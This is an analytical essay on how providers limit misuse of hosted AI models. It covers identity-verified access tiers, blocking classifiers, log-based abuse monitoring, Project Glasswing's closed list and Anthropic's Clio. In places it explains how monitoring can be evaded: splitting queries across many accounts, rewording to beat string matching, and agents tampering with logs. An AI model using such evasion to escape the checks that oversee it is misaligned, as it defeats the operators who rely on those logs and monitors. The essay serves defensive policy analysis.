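# Monitoring and logging versus access restriction for deployed AI systems

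## What access restriction, monitoring and logging each do

A company that runs an AI model and serves it to others (a provider) can limit misuse in two broad ways. It can restrict access by deciding beforehand who may use the model or some of its capabilities. It can also monitor what people do with the model, during use or afterwards, for signs of misuse or malfunction. Monitoring usually depends on logging, which means recording requests, responses, account data and any actions the model takes with software tools, so that someone can examine them later. The provider's customers are the people and organisations that use its model or build on it. Some of them sell products to end users who have no direct contact with the provider.

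These measures all depend on users reaching the model through the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the provider, and Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, sees no reliable way to oversee how people modify or use such a model after release. For models that stay with the provider, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Much of the public detail comes from providers' help pages, which describe procedures but seldom results.

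### The path of one request

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, might ask a model to look for weaknesses in a piece of software. Her request is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the similar example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to patch a product or from someone who wants to break into one. OpenAI publishes its procedure for admitting such users. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, publishes what happens to requests afterwards. Together, the two procedures cover the path from sign-up onwards.

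Verification means checking a person's identity, affiliation or purpose before granting access. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity users, Daybreak, offers approved customers a model that refuses less. According to the programme's help page, individual applicants must have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key whose contents cannot be copied to another device, and then pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026) reports that this check involves a government ID and know-your-customer screening, the kind banks carry out on new clients. OpenAI says in its overview of the programme that it also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and that buying a contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model.

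At this point the provider may know a good deal about the tester, but it has only her description of what she will do with the system. It can check whether that description fits her employer and history, but not whether she will follow it. Records of who users are may also be held separately from records of what they do. When Anthropic asks users of its Claude models for identification, an outside company called Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie under rules that Anthropic sets.

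Approval gives her a credential, which she presents whenever she uses the model. It may be a signed-in account or an API key, a secret string that her software sends with each request. A credential proves that the sender holds it but is only indirect evidence of who the sender is, which is the reason for the physical key. Approval also places her in an access tier, which determines what she can use the model for based on how thoroughly she has been verified. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Under Blue, the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less, but the flagship, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards. Only Red relaxes Astra's safeguards. The tier applies to each request separately. If the tester's software calls the GPT-6.1 Terra model and omits the setting that names her tier, she gets the standard safeguards even if she has been approved.

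A blocking classifier is the first control to examine what the tester is asking. It is a program that assesses a request or a response as it occurs and stops it if it looks harmful. The content filter that Microsoft described in 2025 sorts text into four categories of harm (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, so a cybersecurity request needs other classifiers. OpenAI runs some, and approval for Daybreak does not switch them all off. An approved user may still get a system message and have the request blocked, slowed or rerouted to another model. Separately, the model itself may decline to help. The classifier can assess the text, which was not available at sign-up, but the text does not show whether the code belongs to the tester's client.

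Once a request passes and the provider sends a response, the provider cannot take the response back, but a log entry remains. For AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's trusted access does not automatically include this arrangement.

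Later analysis can detect patterns across many requests that a filter checking one exchange would miss. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring scores patterns of use. The score rises with the volume of severe content and with repeated jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), because repetition suggests intent. Flagged material then goes to automated and human review. Access to prompts for human review is restricted to authorised Microsoft employees, who must use secured workstations and get a team manager's approval for each request to view them. These reviewers confirm or correct the flag, so false positives (legitimate use wrongly flagged as misuse) should be caught at this stage.

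If the reviewers confirm abuse beyond a set threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes enforcement action. Clifford describes the usual escalation as a warning, then a temporary reduction of access, then a ban. A provider may also report the abuse to the authorities. It can re-examine the record until it deletes it, after a retention period that varies by provider and contract.

A provider may know in detail what someone did with its system without knowing who did it. If a tester works through a security product that another company built on Azure, Microsoft sees that company's account. Microsoft says its tool for finding abusive users relies on the user information that customers send with their API calls. If a customer sends none, a thousand end users can look like a single very active user. OpenAI addresses this by contract, barring holders of trusted access from extending it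 to outside users or customer-facing products. This access restriction also makes the logs easier to interpret.

### Four controls, and what each leaves undone

Writers on the subject often confuse four controls. Access restriction determines who may use a system. Blocking determines which requests and answers get through, and it can apply to everyone. Monitoring is the search for misuse, and logging stores the material to be searched. A provider can use any of these controls without the others. For example, a chatbot can be open to everyone but have a strict filter, and a model can be available only to a closed list of vetted laboratories but have no filter.

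Logging is the easiest of the three to overrate. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper, divides auditing into recording compromises and later analysing the records. An analyser goes through the logs to find where someone has broken the security policy. Until a person or a program reads it, even a complete record of an attack has no effect, though it may help investigators if the harm is discovered some other way. Under the Singapore guidance, developers of agents build the logging, and the organisations that deploy the agents set up the monitoring and alerts. This division is sensible, but each side could assume that the other is watching.

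Monitoring has a similar gap if the provider doesn't act on what it finds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines monitoring as detecting attempts to access dangerous capabilities and responding so as to prevent severe harm. The definition is right to include the response, because a provider that watches an account produce malware month after month and leaves it open hasn't limited the misuse. Without a response, monitoring can limit misuse only through deterrence, since people who think someone is watching may hold back or go to more trouble to hide. They are unlikely to believe that for long if nobody ever loses an account.

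The blocking classifier is harder to categorize, and the literature is inconsistent about it. Clifford puts filters among the purely preventive techniques and contrasts them with "monitoring-based restrictions", which respond to misuse or attempts at it. Shah and colleagues list classifiers under monitoring, as a means of detection, and OpenAI refers to classifier-based monitors. Each description is partly right, because the classifier examines use, as monitoring does, and intervenes before the user has the answer, as access restriction does. Blocking can prevent the misuse being attempted, while analysis after the response can only prevent later misuse by the same account, so a claim that monitoring prevents harm could mean either.

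The classifier also connects the other controls. In Clifford's example, if an input filter keeps blocking a user's requests, the user may be flagged as high-risk and then warned or banned. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors. A ban is an access restriction based on what someone did rather than on the documents they showed at sign-up.

### The precedent in computer security

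Computer scientists faced a version of this choice when many people first began to share one machine. The standard treatment is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They imagine a wall around each piece of stored information, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something he knows. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they offered eight design principles to reduce the number of flaws and the damage from each.

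Four of the eight bear directly on access to AI systems:

- Fail-safe defaults: nobody has access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority, which requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.
- Least privilege: each user and program gets the smallest set of powers that the job needs.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, opening a lock takes two keys in different hands.

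The others are economy of mechanism (a design small enough to inspect), open design (security that doesn't rely on keeping the design secret), least common mechanism (as little machinery as possible shared between users) and psychological acceptability (controls easy enough that people routinely use them correctly).

The argument for fail-safe defaults in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also applies to deployed AI systems. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should be let in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone through, which normal use may never reveal. An access tier grants permission and a blocking classifier lists exclusions, so the classifier's misses are likely to be harder to notice, although a tier can also fail unnoticed if it admits an impostor. Least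 privilege also reduces the work of monitoring, a point that both sides of the present debate could use. When a question of misuse arises, fewer programs hold the privilege, so fewer need auditing.

Complete mediation is harder to apply to deployed AI systems. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives an authorisation, and they treat it as the unit of accountability. They allow several individuals to share a principal. A company's API key is often a shared principal of this kind, which makes the company accountable but hides the individuals using the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's guard could also check a name against a list because a file is the same whoever opens it, whereas the tester's sentence about vulnerabilities has a different purpose when a thief writes it.

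After its eight principles, the paper adds two from physical security that it says apply only imperfectly to computers. The first is work factor, the effort needed to get around a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. The second is compromise recording, the idea that a reliable record of a breach can be used in place of more elaborate machinery that prevents it. For example, a thief can easily get papers out of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but has to wreck the cabinet, so the next legitimate user discovers the loss. Knowing about a breach can limit the harm, since an army that knows its tactical plan has leaked can draw up another.

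Saltzer and Schroeder thought that recording computer break-ins was a poor substitute for preventing them. Discovery is hard to guarantee because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the record of the tampering. But they also saw limits to access restriction. The "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and they warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms may create false confidence.

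Practice has since moved towards recording. By the time Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 list, event logging and auditing had become an essential feature of every secure system. But systems used them alongside access control, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted recording as a replacement for it. Engineers have also worked on the problem of altered records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents an auditing system designed to reveal tampering with the log, and describes reliable logs as vital for both real-time detection and later investigation.

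The second 1975 objection, that an attacker can tamper with the log, has lost some force for hosted AI models, because the provider holds the log and a user who only sends text has no obvious way to reach it. An agent with wide permissions on a customer's own machines may be able to reach it, and the Singapore guidance recommends tamper-evidence and log protection there. The first objection, that a breach may leave no visible damage, still stands, since extracting working attack code from a model does not alter the provider's system. A record can also replace prevention only while the owner can still make the loss harmless, as in the example of the tactical plan.

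### When a provider cannot have both in full

A provider can both check identities and read logs. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, for example, combines vetting with classifiers and usage rules that continue to apply after approval. Both controls have drawbacks. Identity checks take users' time and can reduce their goodwill. When Anthropic began asking for passports and driving licences, TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users were already worried about what would happen to their data. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for good-faith work. Monitoring requires skilled reviewers and reduces privacy. Microsoft acknowledges in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* that some customers with confidential or legally regulated data do not want it to process that data for abuse detection, or have no right to allow it.

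Microsoft lets such customers apply for modified monitoring if they meet additional eligibility criteria and attest to specific uses, so they accept more vetting in exchange for less monitoring. OpenAI instead gives vetted users more capability, but does not automatically exempt them from record-keeping. Both approaches raise the question of whether access restriction or monitoring should take priority when resources, privacy or users' patience do not allow both in full.

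## The case for restricting access first

The argument for restricting access first is that some harms cannot be undone. Suppose a provider lets anyone sign up, and its reviewers discover on Tuesday that a customer used the model on Monday to write code for breaking into hospital networks. The provider can close the account, but the customer still has the code and can use it, sell it or post it online. If one working attack is enough to do serious damage, the provider has to decide who gets access before they can use the model.

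Proponents of restricting access first argue that a capability which could cause severe and lasting harm should go only to people the provider has a reason to trust, and that the provider should establish that reason before granting access. They can hold this view while accepting that most users are honest and that reviewers are good at their jobs. Restricting access makes the provider less dependent on recognising misuse in the traffic, which is difficult when an attacker and a defender can type the same sentence. Its mistakes are also easier to correct, because a provider that has been too strict can admit more people later, although the good they would have done in the meantime is lost, whereas a provider that has granted access too widely can't take back what the wrong people have already obtained.

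A blocking classifier could weaken this argument, since it acts before the user has the answer. If a classifier stopped every dangerous response and let the rest through, a provider could open the model to everyone. So the case for restricting access first also assumes that classifiers are not yet good enough, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Serving a model at arm's length

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep AI models on their own servers and let people use them in limited ways without receiving copies. Debate among developers had centred on which model files to publish. Once a file is published, people can inspect it, copy it and pass it on.

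This arrangement makes two sets of controls possible. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. A developer that doesn't want its language model to give medical diagnoses can vet its users and refuse anyone who wants the model for diagnosis, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from evading those rules by retraining the model or building their own version. They include protecting the model file from theft and capping the number of queries, since someone with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them.

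Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved users reached through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (picking keywords out of a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). It could enforce these rules because it could see how people were using the model and block anyone who broke them. It could also change the rules later.

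Withholding part of a published system gives its developer little control over how people use it. Shevlane argued that no amount of how-to information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole system. Developers also can't take back information they have shared, and recipients can pass it on.

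The case for restricting access first extends Shevlane's objections to handing out the model to some of what the model writes, since working attack code is also how-to information. The provider can withdraw the model, but it can't take back answers that users already have. Shevlane didn't have to choose between vetting users and monitoring them, since he counts monitoring among the controls that hosting makes possible, and a provider could host a model and still let anyone sign up. Hosting lets a provider restrict access, but the reason to do so has to come from how dangerous the answers are.

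Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access gives too much power to AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the decisions. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what access, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily make them more equal. For example, selling handcuffs to the public wouldn't give the public the police's power to make arrests. He added that a person with an unrestricted copy can use it freely but has no say over how others use theirs. These are fair points against open release, but they do less to justify an access list that a company draws up by itself, because the outside standards that would answer the objection have to exist first.

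### When a restriction is worth its cost

A provider that turns people away also loses the good they would have done. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they start from a preference against restricting access first. They divide misuse into a chain of events in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and faces a response. Restrictions on capabilities come at the start of the chain, when the provider knows least about what the person will do, so they tend to be blunt. An investigator can later examine what the model produced and how the person used it. This is partly why police mostly find and punish crimes rather than pre-empt them.

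To judge whether a particular restriction is warranted, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

$$\left[\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}\right] \times \left[\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}\right]$$

The left-hand bracket, the value ratio, compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The right-hand bracket, the targetedness ratio, measures how far the restriction falls on misuse rather than on legitimate use. One sentence in the paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but the equation's version fits the argument. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside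 the cost of running it.

Suppose 10,000 people each want to use a model once, and ten of them intend harm. The provider limits access to a closed list, which excludes all ten but also nine-tenths of the legitimate users. The list's targetedness ratio is only about 1.1, because it excludes the two groups at nearly the same rate. If a misuse does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the list blocks about nine times as much good as harm. The two are equal when a misuse does about 900 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. If the provider chooses members well, so that the excluded users account for only half the legitimate value, that threshold falls to about 500.

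The ratio is less useful for choosing between controls. Suppose a classifier would catch eight of the ten misusers and wrongly stop 1 per cent of legitimate users. Its ratio is far better than the list's at any level of harm, yet it lets two misusers through. Once a misuse does more than about 4,400 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the original list gives the better overall result, because the harm from those two misusers outweighs the benefit of the extra legitimate use the list blocks. The case for restricting first applies to capabilities in that range and is hard to make for spam. In practice, nobody knows how many misusers there are or how much harm a rare catastrophe would do, and the choice of control depends heavily on both.

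Anderljung and Hazell name three circumstances that favour restricting capabilities: measures later in the chain are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and a restriction exists that mostly spares legitimate use. Later measures work poorly against nuclear weapons, for example. Missile defences can make confrontation more likely, and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who has the weapons.

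Anderljung and Hazell's closest AI example is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, which normally penalised molecules that it expected to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting such models, filtering out compounds above a toxicity threshold, and setting up an approval process for people with a legitimate need, such as researchers working on countermeasures. They also suggest that the owner log the outputs and who created them, so that police could stop an attack or trace the attacker.

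The proposal supports vetting people before they reach the most dangerous outputs, but it also calls for keeping records, and Anderljung and Hazell use "capability restrictions" to cover filters and traceable outputs as well as limits on access. MegaSyn is also a poor example for the case for restriction, since its makers built it from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell concede that a determined group could train its own model, but argue that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do harm.

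### Project Glasswing

Anthropic provides the clearest recent example of a closed list. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have since fixed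 both.

Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked safeguards that would detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The restrict-first position relies on the same reason. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. In June it said that, as far as it knew, no other developer had strong enough safeguards either. Some outside commentators agreed with the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model, and the software developer Willison (2026) endorsed the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Both relied largely on Anthropic's description of the model.

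Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a chosen group of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

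On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries the company wanted to cover better. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also given access to the model.

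Many other people depend on each partner's code. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In terms of Anderljung and Hazell's equation, Anthropic was trying to keep the most valuable legitimate uses while excluding nearly everyone. Well-known companies also have some reason to behave because they have reputations to lose, though Anthropic doesn't give this as a criterion.

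Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the June announcement doesn't say what they were. In October 2026 Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move to the top tier of its verification programme for security professionals, and the requirements for that tier give some idea of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations in the tier to attest that they have, among other things, phishing-resistant logins, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Most of these measures stop outsiders from getting in through a partner, and only the background checks address whether the partner's own staff can be trusted.

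### What the partners found, and who has checked

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the largest figure and the hardest to check, because the update gives few details. Flaws are usually kept private for up to 90 days while the maintainers fix them. Some of the supporting evidence came from named organisations. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic chose which of these outside results to relay.

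More is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 suspected flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real, but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard. By 2 November, the firms it engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2 per cent valid. Anthropic warns that "valid" includes bugs that were already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The figures also include flaws found by other Claude models, so they don't measure the restricted model alone.

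The software's maintainers have been less impressed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, and found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, and he wrote roughly five months into the project. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, five reported findings turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Garrity still thinks AI tools are very useful for finding flaws, but he thinks the claims are exaggerated.

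Security specialists also disagree about whether Mythos Preview was so much better than other models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that the model finds vulnerabilities better than others, and he objects to being asked to take Anthropic's word. According to Anthropic, the security company XBOW called the model a significant step up over all existing models on its test of web attacks. Schneier and XBOW may be talking about different skills. Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but claims Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. If the gap was mainly in exploitation, that is still a reason to restrict the model, since an attacker needs a working attack and a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

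These results suggest that a closed list can keep much of the benefit of a dangerous model. They don't measure how many attacks the list prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April. The best evidence on that question is the slow pace of repairs. Dashboard figures copied in May by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, show 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6 per cent. By November there were 629 patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12 per cent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. If access had been open in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while nearly all of them were unrepaired.

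The slow repairs also limit what the restriction can achieve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. A closed list gives defenders a head start, but it helps only to the extent that they use the time to make repairs.

### What has to be true for this to work

Restricting access first requires a provider to identify trustworthy users in advance. This was easy for Project Glasswing, because the Linux Foundation is clearly a legitimate organisation. But Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A provider can't know that many applicants well and has to rely on documents, which are better evidence of identity than of intent. Even a trustworthy organisation can employ an untrustworthy person, a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder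 raised in 1975. The argument for restricting access first also rests on the premise that one successful misuse is enough to cause irreversible harm. If so, wrongly admitting one user could be enough too, so the case for also monitoring approved users grows stronger as capabilities become more dangerous.

The case for restricting access first also assumes that outsiders can't get in by stealing a partner's credentials or find the same capability elsewhere. There are already signs that they can find it elsewhere. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post by VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

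Biology has the same problem. Some laboratories print DNA to order and screen the orders to stop anyone from using the service to make a weapon. But someone who owns a DNA printer without a lock can avoid this screening by printing the DNA themselves. Shevlane notes that the printing technology is spreading and that there are now calls for manufacturers to build locks into the machines.

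## The case for open access with monitoring

Proponents of open access object that restriction requires the provider to judge people before they have done anything. An applicant's documents are weak evidence of intent, and she may not have decided yet what she will do. Once she starts using the model, the provider can see what she asks for, how often, and whether many other accounts are asking for the same thing. Proponents conclude that a provider should admit people by default, monitor their use, and exclude those who misuse the system.

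The strongest version of this position removes only the requirement that people show they qualify before they get access. The provider can still run blocking classifiers for all users and close accounts.

Requiring people to apply for access mostly burdens legitimate users. If ten applicants in 10,000 intend harm, the other 9,990 must fill in the form and wait while the provider looks for the ten. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) complained that security systems rarely take account of the risk of refusing access. Povey was writing about office computers, but the same risk is easy to overlook in AI. Providers hear about accounts that send spam, but they never learn what rejected developers would have built, even if those developers complain.

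Restrictions can also drive people to unmonitored alternatives. Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, pointed to a paper on file sharing at work. According to its abstract, employees who can't share files through the official system find other ways to do it, and these rarely offer the same confidentiality or leave the same records, so a strict system may reduce security. The equivalent in AI would be a user who is denied access and downloads an open-weight model instead. The argument depends on how good the substitute is, so it is strong for a model that writes marketing copy but weak for one that can do things no downloadable model can.

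Proponents also argue that a provider can discover unforeseen misuse only by observing it, since a list of banned uses covers only what the provider anticipated. Clifford notes that monitoring can reveal new vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse, which the developer can use to improve its policies and other safeguards. A small trial with vetted users reveals less, because people chosen for their trustworthiness are the least likely to abuse the model. Critics can reply that the provider learns about a new kind of misuse only after someone has attempted it, and if the attempt succeeds, other people are harmed. That may be acceptable for spam, but it is much harder to accept for attacks on hospitals.

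### How OpenAI opened GPT-3

OpenAI moved from restricting access towards open access within about a year and a half. In 2020 it launched an API that gave other companies' software access to GPT-3, but developers had to request access and wait for approval. OpenAI said it was starting with a private beta because it couldn't anticipate all the possible consequences of the technology. Proponents of open access see the same uncertainty as a reason to observe many users rather than begin with a few.

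OpenAI had worried that people would use an earlier model, GPT-2, for disinformation, which is difficult to prevent once a model is open source. Besides approving users, it therefore reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered applications especially vulnerable if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

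OpenAI's separate programme for academic researchers had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020, but the company was starting with a very limited number and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. A researcher studying another subject could expect to wait, however trustworthy she was.

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, which included newer models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, and the ability to review applications before launch and monitor for misuse. It also expected that more developers would find more good uses for the models, which tens of thousands were already using. The announcement gave no figures on the filter's accuracy or the amount of misuse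 caught, so outsiders could not use it to check the claimed progress.

OpenAI opened experimentation while keeping some control over what developers could release to the public. It also banned certain content, including malware, spam and political campaigning. It banned all adult content because, it explained, its system couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable use, and it intended to allow some of this content as the system improved. A provider with open sign-up can therefore still restrict content, and when its monitoring can't separate good use from bad, legitimate users lose some acceptable uses instead of having to wait for access.

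OpenAI opened its image generator, DALL·E 2, in the same way but faster. According to the company's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it admitted 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022 and was adding 1,000 people a week in April. By September it had removed the waitlist, and more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. No team of reviewers could look at that many images, so open access on this scale depends on how much of the monitoring can be automated.

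### From signals to enforcement

A general design for such monitoring predates ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) covers services such as face recognition and translation, which customers could buy with a few clicks and without talking to the provider. One customer might use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse, and another might use it for video surveillance. Some providers vetted each application in advance, but Javadi and colleagues asked what a provider could discover from usage alone.

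One design for monitoring misuse has three components. An Operational Monitor collects data that the provider already needs for billing and managing performance. The large providers charge by the transaction, so they already have a basic record of who used what and how much. An Audit Informer gathers this data, adds more and prepares it for analysis. A Misuse Detector then checks the results for signs of misuse and raises an alert.

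The provider can build a profile of typical use from several kinds of data. Metadata, such as the time, account, network address and size of each request, shows the volume and timing of use without anyone reading the content. The requests and responses show what the customer wanted and got. Processing a request also produces intermediate data, such as the numerical description of a face that a service computes to match it with other faces.

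If the provider knows what misuse would look like, it can test for it directly and flag it automatically. In face recognition, a high rate of requests or a large number of faces in one image could point to surveillance of a population. Repeated searches for the same face in pictures from different settings suggest that someone is tracking a person. Javadi and colleagues also give an example that combines two services. Detecting only placards or only faces may be innocent, but a customer who looks for both in the same pictures could be screening protesters.

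To catch misuse that nobody predicted, the provider can look for activity that is unusual compared with the customer's own past or with what other customers do. A sudden rise in a company's use of face recognition would prompt a review, much as a change in network traffic can reveal an intruder in a computer system. But a customer who misuses the service from the first day has no legitimate history for comparison, and a start-up with a successful product may look just like a surveillance operation. Comparing customers also assumes that most of them behave properly. Javadi and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misuse.

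The provider also needs to group related requests and accounts. Someone trying to reconstruct a model's training data from its answers may spread the queries over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Grouping the accounts can reveal what they have in common, such as the same unusual request in slightly different words.

The design goes no further than the alert, so human review, enforcement and any correction of the safeguards have to be handled separately afterward. Javadi and colleagues proposed the design as a concept and didn't test it on real customers. Anthropic has published a fuller account of a system in use.

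### Clio

Chatbots are harder to monitor than face recognition because people can ask them for almost anything. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models, which received millions of messages a day. Language models do most of the reading.

It works in several steps:

1. A model goes through each conversation and extracts attributes such as its topic and language. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
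2. Another program converts each topic summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neighbouring summaries into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description for it.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.
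5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by language, for instance, or by how often the model refused to help.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. At that price, a provider can afford to examine very large samples.

In ordinary research, analysts see clusters instead of individual conversations. The models have instructions to leave out private details when they summarise conversations and describe clusters. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Finally, a model grades each cluster description for privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations,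 they found no private data in the clusters.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can link results to individual accounts so that it can take action against them. A small number of authorised staff can see these results. Because of these changes, the reassuring privacy audit provides little evidence about how well the enforcement version protects privacy. This version also excludes some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

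#### What Anthropic found with it

The best example of usage revealing intent is a group of many accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of their conversations broke Anthropic's rules when read alone, but Clio put them in one large cluster. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, which the rules prohibit, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In a third, a few accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say several of these users varied their text enough to escape a search for matching strings, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meaning.

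No application form would have revealed these schemes. However, an identity check might have made it harder to open so many accounts, so the cases also give some support to restricting access.

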